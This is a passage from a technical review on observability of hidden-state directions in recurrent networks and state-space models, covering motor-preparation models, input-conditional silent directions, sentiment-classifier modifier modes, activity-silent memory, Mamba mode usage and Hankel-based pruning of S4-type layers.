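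If $C$ stands for the connection to the muscles, Kaufman and colleagues found changes $\delta$ for which $C\delta$ is close to zero. This result covers only $T=0$ and doesn't establish whether $CA^k\delta$ is zero later. If preparation shapes the coming movement, $CA^k\delta$ must be nonzero for some $k>0$. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* later applied the same division to many brain regions, with licking as the movement, and defined null dimensions as those in which activity does not directly affect licking. Such a dimension can still be observable, because activity in it may affect licking indirectly.

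The explanation may not hold for every movement. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on the study, argued that it appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied monkeys that follow a moving object with their eyes. Preparatory changes in firing predicted the eye movement, which they count as evidence against the null-space account in this system. They propose that the brain area they recorded from sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, instead of commanding the movement. Its activity could then lie in directions that the readout uses and still have no effect until the object moves.

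### Immediate and prospective potency

Kao, Sadabadi and Hennequin (2021), in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, calculated which changes during movement preparation affect later output. Their main model of the motor cortex has 160 excitatory and 40 inhibitory neurons with ReLU activation. A linear readout of the excitatory neurons gives the shoulder and elbow torques for a simulated arm. Kao and colleagues fitted the readout and eight starting states so that the network, released from each state, would move the hand 20 cm in one of eight directions. They also required the readout to give zero torque at every starting state.

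Each starting state is therefore silent at first, yet it determines the whole movement. Kao and colleagues distinguish its immediate potency, meaning its direct effect on the torques, from its prospective potency, meaning the effect on the torques over the entire movement. For a direction $d$ of length 1, they measure prospective potency as $d^\top Qd$, where $Q$ solves

$$A^\top Q + QA + C^\top C = 0, \qquad A = W - I,$$

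and $W$ contains the recurrent weights. This is the continuous-time Lyapunov equation for the observability Gramian. It treats the network as linear, which is a good approximation here because few neurons fall silent, and Kao and colleagues checked the resulting errors against simulations with the ReLU in place.

They then perturbed the starting state by the same amount in three kinds of direction:

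- Prospectively potent perturbations changed the neurons' activity, the torques and the path of the hand.
- Prospectively readout-null perturbations also changed the activity considerably, but the changes cancelled in the readout and the hand moved as before.
- Prospectively dynamic-null perturbations met recurrent dynamics that suppressed them, so they caused little later change even in the activity.

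The two null kinds look the same at the output because both make $d^\top Qd$ small. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix in the Lyapunov equation gives a second Gramian, which measures the later change in the whole state, and this separates them. A linear layer with $A=\operatorname{diag}(0.9,\,0.9,\,0.1)$ and $C=(1,\,1,\,0.1)$ has one direction of each kind:

| Perturbation | Kind | Summed squared change in output | Summed squared change in state |
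|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | potent | 10.5 | 5.26 |
| $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | readout-null | 0 | 5.26 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | dynamic-null | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The distinction matters when the readout changes. If a new output were the difference between the first two units, the readout-null perturbation would affect it. The dynamic-null perturbation fades after about one step, so it can have a large effect only through a readout with a large weight on the third unit. An experimenter who finds no change in one output should therefore record the hidden state before predicting the effect on other outputs.

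Two torques can reveal at most two dimensions at any one moment. Over the whole movement, Kao and colleagues found an effective dimension of about 8 out of 200. They measured it with the participation ratio of the eigenvalues $q_i$ of $Q$,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i q_i\big)^2}{\sum_i q_i^2},$$

which is 8 if eight eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The ratio does not count exact zeros, however. For the eigenvalues 1, ½, ¼ and so on, it is 3, although every direction has some effect. The result therefore means that a few directions dominate, and it doesn't show that the other 192 are strictly unobservable.

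Kao and colleagues simulated a perturbation during movement preparation that shows how a deviation's size differs from its potency. Their model included a feedback loop through the thalamus that steers the cortex towards a suitable starting state. They strongly excited 60% of the inhibitory neurons for 400 milliseconds. After the excitation ended, the deviation soon disappeared from the subspace that distinguishes the eight reaches. It persisted in another subspace, whose prospective potency was 729 times lower, and the hand still moved accurately. When they shuffled the remaining deviations among the neurons just before the movement, which keeps their total size but changes their direction, the reaches became inaccurate.

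An effect can be delayed without any growth in activity. Kao and colleagues changed the coordinates of trained networks so that activity could only decay after the start of the movement, and adjusted the readout and starting states to match. In the linear approximation, the new networks produced exactly the same torques. Changing the coordinates can therefore alter transient growth in the hidden state, but it does not alter the output's response.

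The result also depends on which output the experimenter watches. The network produced small torques as it moved to a starting state. Kao and colleagues had to switch these off because the arm's mechanics integrate torque twice. Even a small, brief torque can leave the hand moving, so the effect on its position can keep growing after the torque has returned to normal.

### When silent directions are useful

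A network that can produce a movement using only inputs during the movement does not need to prepare. Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024), in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, asked when earlier inputs are worthwhile. They gave 200-neuron networks random readouts and computed the inputs that would move the arm quickly and accurately, keep it still before the start signal, and use little input energy. Their preparation index is the summed squared input before the start signal divided by that after it. With delays longer than 300 milliseconds, the index levelled off at about 1.3, so the best strategy used more input energy before the signal than after.

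They first examined networks of two units in which one unit, the source, drives the other, the sink, as $a$ drives $b$ above. When the arm responded to the sink, the best strategy was to load the source in advance, and the preparation index was about 0.54. When the arm responded to the source, the only silent direction was the sink, which has no influence on the source, so preparation was useless and the index was about 0.

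For larger networks, Schimel and colleagues summarized these conditions in two numbers. Let the rows of $C_\perp$ be $N-2$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the null space of the readout, and let $P$ be the controllability Gramian when every neuron has its own input. Then

$$\alpha = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_\perp QC_\perp^\top)}{N-2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(CPC^\top)}{2}.$$

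The first number, $\alpha$, is the average prospective potency of the directions that have no immediate effect on the output. The second, $\beta$, measures how easily inputs can move the readout. Preparation should be most useful when $\alpha$ is high and $\beta$ is low, because changes along those directions then have large later effects, while moving the output directly takes large inputs.

Schimel and colleagues fitted a linear formula in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to half of a set of networks of the same type as the original model. On the other half, the formula accounted for 93% of the variance in the preparation index. Alone, $\alpha$ accounted for 35% and $\beta$ for 30%. Without refitting, the formula accounted for 69% of the variance across networks with oscillatory or random weights. They removed the ReLU for this test, which made the Gramians exact, so the result doesn't show how well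 $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would predict the index in strongly nonlinear networks.

Algebra helps explain why neither number is enough alone. When every neuron has its own input, $\operatorname{tr}(CPC^\top)$ equals $\operatorname{tr}(Q)$, the total prospective potency of all $N$ perpendicular directions. The null space contributes $(N-2)\alpha$ of that total, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ tend to rise together, and $2\beta-(N-2)\alpha$ is the potency of the readout directions. In the two-unit network above, this difference is 2.8 whether the output is $a$ or $b$, but the null space's share of the total is 98% when the output is $b$ and zero when it is $a$. This fits what Schimel and colleagues also found in two-unit networks, where the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ predicted preparation better than their difference did.

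Silent changes can continue after the output becomes active. In simulated sequences of two reaches, preparatory activity rose before each reach, even when the hand barely paused between them. An experimenter who perturbs the state during the first reach may therefore have to observe the second to see the effect. *When preparation pays off* (Churchland, 2024) suggests that brains may also use silent changes to correct and cancel movements.

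### Choosing an observation horizon

In a linear layer, the part of the effect that falls after the horizon has an exact formula:

$$\delta^\top\big(W_o - W_o^{(T)}\big)\delta = \delta^\top(A^\top)^{T+1}\,W_o\,A^{T+1}\delta.$$

The right-hand side is the full Gramian's score for what remains of the perturbation after $T+1$ steps. If $\delta$ excites a single mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the missed share of the summed squared effect is $|\lambda|^{2(T+1)}$. With the time constant $\tau = |1/\log|\lambda||$, a horizon of about $1.5\tau$ captures 95% of the summed squared effect, and $2.3\tau$ captures 99%.

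When a perturbation excites several modes, the slowest one that affects the readout sets the horizon. In the earlier two-layer example, the first layer's eigenvalue of 0.9 does not appear in the model's output, so the second layer's 0.5 determines the horizon. For a mode with a time constant of 1,000 tokens, like the slowest one in the Yelp classifier, the rule gives a horizon of 1,500 tokens. Most reviews are much shorter than that, so the experimenter should watch the output until the review ends.

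Non-normal networks can need longer horizons than this rule gives. When $a$ drives $b$, the time constant is 4.5 steps and the rule gives $T=6$. That horizon would capture 95% of a purely decaying effect, but it captures only 55% of the effect of perturbing $a$. Capturing 95% of that effect takes 14 steps. The exact formula gives the correct horizon in both cases, so the time constant is best used as a first guess.

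Schimel and colleagues' work indirectly supports scaling the horizon with the time constant. Their optimal inputs made little use of time earlier than 300 milliseconds before the start signal, and the inputs began earlier when the neurons' time constant was longer. They suggest that the effects of inputs that arrive too early fade. But 300 milliseconds is not itself an observation horizon, because the slowest mode of such a network lasts about 750 milliseconds by construction, and the optimal strategy also weighs the penalty on early inputs against their benefit.

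A nonlinear network may have no single decay rate, so a horizon that is long enough for one text may be too short for another. If a GRU unit's other connections are weak, it keeps a perturbation for about 100 steps while its update gate stays at 0.01, but for only one or two steps when the gate is at 0.5. *Non-uniform Observability for Moving Horizon Estimation and stability with respect to additive perturbation* (2021) defines the Gramian of a nonlinear system for a specific initial state, horizon and input sequence.

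In chaotic networks, tiny differences between states grow until they are as large as the activity itself, and no horizon is long enough. The integral that defines $Q$ diverges for these networks, so Kao and colleagues replaced $Q$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally important. They acknowledge that this probably overestimates how many directions matter. The number of silent directions in such a network depends on how long the experimenter watches the output, so the result is hard to interpret unless the horizon is also reported.

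The empirical Gramian in *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks* (2017) also has an explicit horizon, $T$. One set of long runs gives the Gramian for every shorter horizon, because the experimenter can stop the sum at any step. Plotting its eigenvalues against $T$ shows whether they have levelled off, at least for the tested states and inputs.

Comparing hidden states gives a firmer rule for when to stop watching the output. The experimenter runs a perturbed and an unperturbed copy of the model on the same inputs and compares all their hidden states at each step. Once these states are identical, no later output can differ, whatever inputs follow. If the outputs agree but the states still differ, the null result applies only to the steps and inputs tested, because a later input might reveal the difference.

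### Cutting the recurrent route only

Many units affect the output both directly and through later states. The Lyapunov equation for $W_o$ divides the effect between these two routes:

$$W_o = C^\top C + A^\top W_oA.$$

An ordinary ablation combines a unit's immediate effect on the output with its delayed effect, which passes through the recurrent weights. To isolate the delayed effect, the experimenter can remove the unit's value from the recurrent update but leave it in place for the readout. In the three-unit chain, doing this to the first unit has the same effect as an ordinary ablation, while doing it to the third has no effect.

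Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, used this design on a simulated agent that had to stop at a reward zone on a track. The agent's network had 512 ReLU units and had to estimate the agent's position from its speed. They set each unit's recurrent outputs to zero in turn for a whole trial, left its connections to the output layer intact, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved. They fed the network precomputed inputs, so a change in the agent's behavior could not alter later inputs. They could shift the stopping place predictably by changing the activity of fewer than 2% of the units when they chose units for their effect on behavior. They needed larger groups when they chose units by their contribution to a leading principal component of the activity.

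The recurrent route can also remove an effect. When Hawes and Nolan changed the speed signal for one step, the network's estimate of its location was wrong at that step, but the network corrected it at the next. When they first reduced the recurrent weights to their two strongest components, the error remained. With the original weights, measuring only the first step would have overestimated the lasting effect of the change. These results come from one network in a single preprint.

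## State directions that stay silent until a particular input, 2017 to 2026

A longer observation horizon does not help if the inputs after a perturbation never bring it to the output. Take a unit $m$ that keeps its value, and an output that also depends on an input $x_t$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$m_t = m_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = x_t\,m_t.$$

Adding 1 to $m$ changes each later output by the value of $x$ at that step. If $x$ stays at 0, the entry of $W_o$ for $m$ is zero at every horizon. If $x$ is 1 in a random 1% of steps, each step adds 0.01 to the entry on average. A unit that always contributes to the output with weight 0.1 has the same average entry, but adding 1 to it changes every output by 0.1, while adding 1 to $m$ changes only about 1% of outputs, each by 1. In about 37% of 100-step continuations, $x$ is never 1, so the change to $m$ has no effect on the output.

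Input-conditional observability means that a change to the hidden state affects the output only if a particular input arrives later. Averaging over contexts hides this effect, so experimenters have to keep the results for different later inputs separate to find it.

### The unobservable subspace of one input sequence

Suppose a network is linear in its state once the inputs are fixed:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t), \qquad y_t = C(x_t)\,h_t.$$

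For one sequence $x$ of current and later inputs, the perturbations at step $t$ that never change the output form the subspace

$$\mathcal N(x) = \{\delta : C(x_{t+k})\,A(x_{t+k})\cdots A(x_{t+1})\,\delta = 0 \text{ for } k = 0, 1, 2, \dots\}.$$

A direction can safely be called silent only if it lies in $\mathcal N(x)$ for every sequence of interest. The kernel of the average of finitely many sequences' Gramians is the intersection of their subspaces $\mathcal N(x)$, because a sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero. A direction with an exact zero in the average is therefore silent for all of those sequences, but a small value does not establish this. In a network that is nonlinear in its state, whether a direction is silent also depends on the state and on the size of $\delta$.

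Testing a few simple sequences can be misleading even in a tiny network. Let three units pass a value along, with $r$ as the output:

$$q_t = (1-x_t)\,p_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = x_t\,q_{t-1}.$$

New inputs may also write into $p$, but its old value does not stay there. A perturbation of $p$ reaches the output only if the next two inputs are 0 and then 1.

| Later inputs | Silent directions |
|---|---|
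| 0, 0, 0, … | $p$ and $q$ |
| 1, 1, 1, … | $p$ |
| 0, 1, … | $q$ |

Every direction affects the output under at least one of the three sequences, but an experimenter who tried only constant inputs would conclude that $p$ has no effect. No single sequence of zeros and ones reveals both $p$ and $q$, because the next input always erases one of them.

### Inputs that reveal every difference

The same network behaves differently with real-valued inputs. If $x$ is held at 0.5, adding 1 to $q$ changes the next output by 0.5, and adding 1 to $p$ changes the output after that by 0.25. Almost any other pair of real inputs would also reveal both changes.

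In *Single-input observability of continuous-time systems*, Sussmann (1978) called an input universal if it produces different outputs from any two states that some input can distinguish. He proved that universal inputs always exist for continuous-time systems built from analytic functions, which are functions, such as tanh, that equal a convergent power series near every point. Universal inputs are also generic among infinitely differentiable inputs, which means roughly that exceptions are rare and that an arbitrarily small change can make an exception universal.

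Natural data may still never give a language model a universal input. Tokens come from a finite list, so nobody can change one slightly, and the three-unit network shows that two allowed input values may not be enough. The theorem also assumes exact measurement. In the gate example, changing $x$ from 0 to 0.000001 makes the input universal, but the output then changes by only a millionth of the perturbation. Training text is also not a generic sample of all possible inputs, and a test set drawn from the same source won't open a gate that the training text never opens.

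Several input sequences can together reveal every state direction even when no single sequence does. In the three-unit network, "1" and "0, 1" are enough. *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* gives a number of experiments that is enough for analytic systems in general, and the unknown components of a hidden state can be treated as the parameters. But the underlying theory lets the inputs vary continuously, so this number does not carry over to tokens.

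The choice of test inputs also matters in the related problem of identifying an unknown system. Sontag, Wang and Megretski (2008), in *Universal Inputs for Identifiability and Observability*, studied bilinear systems, whose state matrix is $A + xN$. They showed that neither constant inputs nor a single pulse can identify such systems in general, but that pulses of one fixed height and varying length can under mild conditions. Repeating one test word for the whole observation horizon is equivalent to a constant input, so it is a poor way to look for hidden effects.

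Recording more outputs reduces the number of inputs that hide part of a network's state. In a two-unit bilinear system whose output is the first unit, the second unit affects the next output with weight $a_{12} + x\,n_{12}$, where $x$ is the input. Unless $n_{12}$ is zero, holding $x$ at $-a_{12}/n_{12}$ prevents the second unit from affecting the output. *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems* notes that observability under every input is not generic for bilinear systems. However, Balde and Jouan (1998), in *Genericity of observability of control-affine systems*, found that it is generic for a wide class of systems with one input and at least two outputs, if the inputs are suitably smooth.

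### Gates in LSTMs and GRUs

An LSTM's output gate works much like $x$ in the gate example. Raising a memory cell from 0 to 1 changes its activation by 0.008 if the output gate is at 0.01, and by 0.75 if the gate is at 0.99. In the standard LSTM, the gates and candidates at the next step depend on the activation and not directly on the cell, so a closed output gate also blocks the recurrent route. The cell can still keep its content while the output gate is closed. With a forget gate at 0.99, 37% of a perturbation remains after 100 steps, and a later word that opens the output gate can let it affect the output.

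A GRU has no output gate, so the layer outputs its hidden state directly. A perturbation to that state therefore changes the layer's output immediately, although it may not affect later layers. While a unit's reset gate is closed, a perturbation to the unit stays silent in the model's output only if the unit's weights into the update and reset gates and into later layers are close to zero. If the update gate replaces the unit's value before the reset gate opens, no later input can recover the perturbation.

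### "Not" and "extremely" in a sentiment classifier

The line attractor in the Yelp classifiers explains how they add up positive and negative words, but not how they handle "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found the mechanism for handling such phrases in directions away from the line.

They began with an artificial language of words worth between −2 and 2 points. One modifier, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reversed the sign of the next four. In a GRU trained to keep the running total, each modifier pushed the state off the line for as long as its effect lasted, which was one step for "extremely" and four for "not". Removing a single fast mode from the state after "extremely" eliminated the modifier's effect on the word "bad". For "not", they had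 to remove a pair of oscillating modes.

To find which words were modifiers in the real GRU, they started from a state $h^*$ on the line, fed the network each of the 10,000 most common words separately, and measured how much the Jacobian with respect to the next input changed. Words that caused large changes included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and also "zero" and "worst". Principal component analysis of the states after these words, with the direction of the line removed, gave two components that explained 96.2% of the variance. The two leading components of ordinary activity did not contain these directions, so an analysis limited to those components would have missed the modifiers.

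Since the readout is nearly parallel to the line, moving the state away from the line hardly changes the current prediction. It does change the effect of the next words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the input Jacobian $B(h)$ with

$$B(h) \approx B(h^*) + \sum_{p}\big(m_p^\top(h-h^*)\big)\,M_p,$$

where $m_p$ is a direction in the state and $M_p$ a fixed matrix. Three such terms captured 98% of the variation across modifiers. If $w$ is the readout vector, a perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes the effect of the next word $x$ by about $\sum_p (m_p^\top\delta)(w^\top M_p x)$. This has the form of the gate example, with a stored value multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. An empty input gives zero, and so does a word for which every $w^\top M_p x$ is zero.

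The right word also has to arrive before the perturbation decays. The two modifier components had average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens, so about 2% and 10% of a perturbation remain after ten tokens.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested the account by removing directions from the state.

| Intervention on the Yelp GRU | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the words of each review | about −4 points |
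| Remove three modifier directions at every step | about the same as shuffling |
| Remove three random directions at every step | negligible |
| Remove two modifier directions from the initial state only | −0.17 points (68 reviews) |
| Remove two random directions from the initial state only | none |
| Add 50 empty tokens after each review | −0.05 points (20 reviews) |

In individual test sentences, removing the modifier directions made "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" move the prediction like plain "awesome", but the network still added up the words' contributions. The learned initial state has large modifier components, which give extra weight to the first words of a review. The last row concerns a separate effect, in which two other modes, with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens, temporarily increase each word's influence on the readout. This effect fades during the empty tokens,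 before the network gives its answer.

Random directions are a weak baseline here too, since they usually hold little of the network's activity. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found separate evidence by adding fading modifiers, and extra weight for the beginning and end of a review, to a bag-of-words classifier. Its accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, close to the GRU's 95.84%. They found similar modifier directions in an LSTM and an update-gate network, but no clear ones in a plain recurrent network.

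### Probing silent memories in people

Neuroscientists have used a neutral input to look for stored information that ongoing brain activity does not show. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, asked people to remember the orientations of visual patterns and recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). During the delay, they flashed a stimulus that was the same whatever the person was remembering. When a person would need an orientation later but was not currently attending to it, the researchers could not reliably decode it before the flash but could decode it from the response to the flash. Once a cue had told people that they could forget an item, the researchers could no longer decode it from that response. They also report that the hidden states predicted memory performance.

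They interpreted this as an "activity-silent" memory, which the brain might store in temporary changes to the connections between neurons. In the gate example, $m$ would be the strength of those connections and $x$ would be the flash. *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex* also describes the remembered content as a change in how the network responds, which an impulse of activity can reveal.

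Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021), in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, reanalyzed the recordings and disputed that the memories were silent. They could decode the unattended orientations throughout the delay from the strength of alpha waves (oscillations at about 10 cycles per second). Decoding from raw voltage fell just short of significance when they pooled all the data ($p = 0.06$). In the sessions with good decoding early in the delay, it succeeded, including just before the flash ($p = 0.039$). Forgotten items remained undecodable. The original null result before the flash may therefore have been due to low statistical power.

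Barbosa and colleagues offer two explanations for the flash's effect that do not require silent storage. The flash might make the recordings less variable from trial to trial, so that a weak existing signal is easier to detect, or it might strengthen an active memory. Variability did fall after the flash, whereas it rose in a simulated network with silent storage. In a *Correction* (2022), they withdrew a graph that had shown the flash working only in sessions with a sustained signal, because their choice of baseline made it uninterpretable. The evidence for decoding before the flash does not depend on that graph. They also found that magnetic pulses to the brain, which can affect memory performance, increased variability. That would fit silent storage, though small differences in the coil's position could also increase variability.

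The dispute is not settled. *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout* cites later work by Wolff and colleagues against the reduced-variability explanation. It also finds that readout improves when a task-irrelevant feature matches, which is hard to explain if the flash only reduces noise in general. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* uses the more cautious term "activity-quiescent".

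A recurrent model is easier to test because an experimenter can record its whole state without noise and run two copies that differ only in the stored content. If the copies' outputs are identical before the probe and different after it, the content was strictly silent. If the outputs differ slightly even before the probe, the probe only amplified a signal already visible in them.

### Shifting use of modes in Mamba-1

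In Mamba-1, the current token affects both what enters the state and what leaves it. Each channel of a layer has 16 separate modes, with the update and output

$$h_{t,i} = e^{\Delta_t a_i}\,h_{t-1,i} + \Delta_t B_{t,i}\,u_t, \qquad y_t = g_t\Big(\sum_i C_{t,i}\,h_{t,i} + D\,u_t\Big).$$

Here $u_t$ is the channel's input and $a_i$ is a fixed negative number. The step size $\Delta_t$, the write vector $B_t$, the read vector $C_t$ and the output gate $g_t$ all depend on the input. (Mamba-2 has input-dependent read vectors too.) Adding $\delta$ to mode $i$ changes the channel's output $k$ steps later by

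$$g_{t+k}\,C_{t+k,i}\,e^{a_i(\Delta_{t+1}+\dots+\Delta_{t+k})}\,\delta,$$

so the product $g\,C_i$ acts as $x$ does in the gate example.

Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured how much each mode contributes to the output on different texts. The contribution of mode $i$ at step $t$ is $c_{t,i} = g_tC_{t,i}h_{t,i}$. Because the modes do not interact, leaving a set of them out of the output for a whole window of text causes a summed squared error of exactly

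$$\sum_{i,j\ \text{left out}} G_{ij}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_t c_{t,i}\,c_{t,j}.$$

One run therefore gives the error in the layer's output for every possible set. Bhattacharya measured the effect on the whole model separately.

He used 1,024-token windows of English prose, code and technical text, and kept 8 of the 16 modes in each channel. One method kept the same 8 for every window, chosen by their average contribution on other windows. The other kept the 8 with the largest contributions in the window under test. In the most affected layer of each Mamba-1 model, choosing the modes separately for each window roughly halved the error. The slow modes moved in and out of the top 8 most often.

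To find the cause, Bhattacharya held one signal at a time at its average value in the 130-million-parameter model. The table gives the error with the window's own modes divided by the error with the fixed modes. A ratio near 1 means the fixed modes are about as good as the window's own.

| Signal held at its average | Median ratio in the affected layers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Write vector $B_t$ | 0.96 |
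| Read vector $C_t$ | 0.84 |
| Step size $\Delta_t$ | 0.72 |

Most of the shift therefore comes from changes in which modes the input writes into, and a smaller part comes from changes in which modes the output reads. Only the smaller part is input-conditional observability. A mode that seems unimportant on prose may just be close to zero there, and adding a vector to it might still change the output considerably.

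In the same model, keeping the fixed half of the modes raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 12.38 to 14.16, while choosing the modes separately for each window lowered it to 11.84. The last figure is not a fair estimate of what pruning could achieve, because Bhattacharya chose the modes using the same tokens he scored them on. When he chose modes on the first half of each window and scored the second half, only 25% of the advantage over the fixed choice remained. Results from one passage may therefore not hold a few hundred tokens later.

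All of this comes from a single preprint. In every layer, turnover in the top 8 modes was larger between kinds of text than within one kind, but the ratio in a pilot was 1.28, below the threshold of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance.

### Searching for an input that reveals the difference

If a perturbation shows no effect on ordinary continuations, the experimenter can look for inputs that reveal it:

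1. Continue the search only while the hidden states of the perturbed and unperturbed copies differ.
2. Try natural continuations of many kinds, such as negation, code, quotations and direct questions about earlier text. Record the largest output change for each kind.
3. Screen single tokens. For an output with readout vector $w$, the score $w^\top\big(B(h+\delta)-B(h)\big)x$ estimates how much the perturbation changes the effect of token $x$, and one pair of Jacobians gives it for the whole vocabulary. Run the highest-scoring tokens through the real model, because the score is only a linear approximation.
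4. Extend the search to sequences. Keep continuations that preserve a large state difference, even if the output has not changed yet. In the three-unit network, neither 0 nor 1 reveals a change to $p$ at the next step, but after 0 the change survives in $q$, and a following 1 reveals it.
5. Repeat any success from other saved states and with random directions of the same size. A strange input may make the output sensitive to almost every perturbation.
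6. Run the same search on a direction with a known conditional effect, such as a modifier direction in a sentiment network. If the search misses that effect, its failure elsewhere means little.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, so no search of this kind can be complete. For networks that are linear in the state, algebra can replace the search. The experimenter starts with the directions that $C(x)$ sends to zero for every token $x$, keeps those that every $A(x)$ maps back into the set, and repeats until the set stops shrinking, which takes at most $n$ rounds. The directions that remain are silent under every sequence. According to Sontag and colleagues, Grasselli and Isidori used a shrinking sequence of subspaces in 1977 to prove that observable bilinear systems have universal inputs.

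Without such a proof, the conclusion depends on how the experimenter chose the inputs. If 1,000 independent continuations sampled from one body of text show no effect, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of continuations from that source would show an effect large enough to detect. This supports predicting that ablating the direction would rarely have a detectable effect on similar text, provided the tested perturbations were as large as the ablation would be. A targeted search that finds no effect gives no such percentage, because its inputs are not a random sample, but it makes a simple trigger less likely. Neither result justifies deleting the direction from a model that will receive other kinds of input.

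## Hankel spectra of time-invariant state-space layers, 2022 to 2026

An experimenter does not need to search for revealing inputs if a layer's matrices never change. This is true of layers in S4 (the structured state-space model of 2021), S5 (the simplified version by Smith, Warrington and Linderman) and the linear recurrent unit (LRU). Their nonlinear functions act only on the recurrence's output, so Moore's 1981 theory applies exactly to the recurrence.

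S4 runs a separate small system for each input channel and mixes the channels afterwards, while S5 runs one system that takes in all channels together. A state size of 16 therefore means a hidden state of 256 numbers in an S4 layer with 16 channels, but only 16 in an S5 layer.

### Exact Gramians for a diagonal layer

S5, the LRU and the later versions of S4 use a diagonal matrix $A$ with complex entries $\lambda_i$. The LRU writes each entry as $\lambda = \exp(-e^{\nu} + ie^{\phi})$ and trains $\nu$ and $\phi$, so $|\lambda|$ stays below 1 and the layer is always stable. The division formula for real eigenvalues carries over with complex conjugates, as Forgione, Mejari and Piga (2024), in *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models*, show:

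$$(W_c)_{ij} = \frac{(BB^*)_{ij}}{1-\lambda_i\bar\lambda_j}, \qquad (W_o)_{ij} = \frac{(C^*C)_{ij}}{1-\bar\lambda_i\lambda_j}.$$

The bar denotes the complex conjugate, and the star the conjugate transpose. Computing each Gramian for a layer with 100 states takes 10,000 divisions. The eigenvalues of $W_cW_o$ take longer to compute, but Chahine and colleagues needed only about three seconds to balance and truncate a layer with 512 states. The LRU outputs only the real part of $Ch$. Taking the real part cannot increase an error, so the truncation bound still holds, although $W_o$ can overstate the effect of a perturbation.

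In an LRU, the variance of a state is a poor guide to how long it retains input. The layer multiplies the write weights of mode $i$ by $\sqrt{1-|\lambda_i|^2}$, which cancels the denominator in $(W_c)_{ii}$. A mode that lasts 1,000 steps therefore has the same variance as one that fades at once, if their write weights were equal before this scaling.

A mode's own score can also be misleading. Take two modes with

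$$A = \operatorname{diag}(0.9,\ 0.8), \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Alone, the modes would have Hankel singular values of 5.26 and 2.78. Together they partly cancel in the output, and the formulas give 3.09 and 0.60 for the pair. Deleting the second mode can cause an output error of up to 5 times the size of the input, while balanced truncation to one state limits the error to 1.21 times. The remaining state has an eigenvalue of 0.96, which differs from the eigenvalues of both original modes.

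### Truncating layers after training

The first results with balanced truncation were discouraging. Ezoe and Sato (2024), in *Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers*, trained four-layer S4 models with 16 channels to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a task from the Long Range Arena, whose benchmarks use sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 elements. With 128 states per channel, one model classified 82.2% of the test reviews correctly. Its Hankel spectrum was nearly flat, so in theory truncation should damage it. Halving the number of states reduced accuracy to 50.1%, which is chance.

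Retraining raised the accuracy of a model cut to 8 states per channel from 50.4% to 84.1%, while a model trained from scratch with 8 states reached 80.7%. Much of the gain over the original model came from the extra training, because retraining the full model without truncation also raised its accuracy, to 83.6%. Ezoe and Sato acknowledge that they don't know why their method works. Eight states per channel are enough for the task, but the original model evidently depended on many more, so accuracy after retraining does not predict how an ablation would affect the original model.

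Gwak, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models*, removed states without retraining. Their method, LAST, deletes modes in the layer's existing coordinates. For each mode it computes the largest factor by which the mode alone can amplify an input,

$$g_i = \frac{\|C_i\|\,\|B_i\|}{1-|\lambda_i|},$$

where $B_i$ and $C_i$ are the mode's write and read weights. This peak gain is $1+|\lambda_i|$ times the Hankel value that the mode would have alone. To compare layers, LAST ranks the modes within each layer and divides $g_i^2$ by the sum of the squared gains of that mode and all those ranked above it. Squared gains of 4, 1 and 1 thus become scores of 1, 0.2 and 0.17. The top mode always scores 1, which protects each layer from losing all its states early.

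On average, Gwak and colleagues removed 33% of the states from S5-type models, which lowered accuracy by 0.52%, and 26% of the states from S4-type models, which lowered it by 0.32%. These averages include tasks on which they could remove no states. Their results are closer to an ablation study than Ezoe and Sato's are, because deleting a mode is the same as setting it to zero at every step.

The printed error bound for one layer needs correction. It adds the squared gains of the deleted modes, so for two identical modes with gain 1, the bound on the squared error is 2 times the squared input. But deleting both modes can change the output by twice the size of the input, which makes the squared error 4 times the squared input. Adding the gains before squaring gives a valid bound, if the activation function does not amplify differences.

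*AIRE-Prune* (2026) also keeps the diagonal coordinates, but scores each state by the energy of its response to a single pulse. This can rank states differently than peak gain does. A mode with $\lambda = 0.99$ and a combined write and read weight of 0.1 has a peak gain of 10 and a pulse energy of 0.50. A mode with $\lambda = 0.5$ and a weight of 1 has a peak gain of 2 and a pulse energy of 1.33. The slow mode matters more for a long constant input, and the fast one for inputs that vary independently from step to step.

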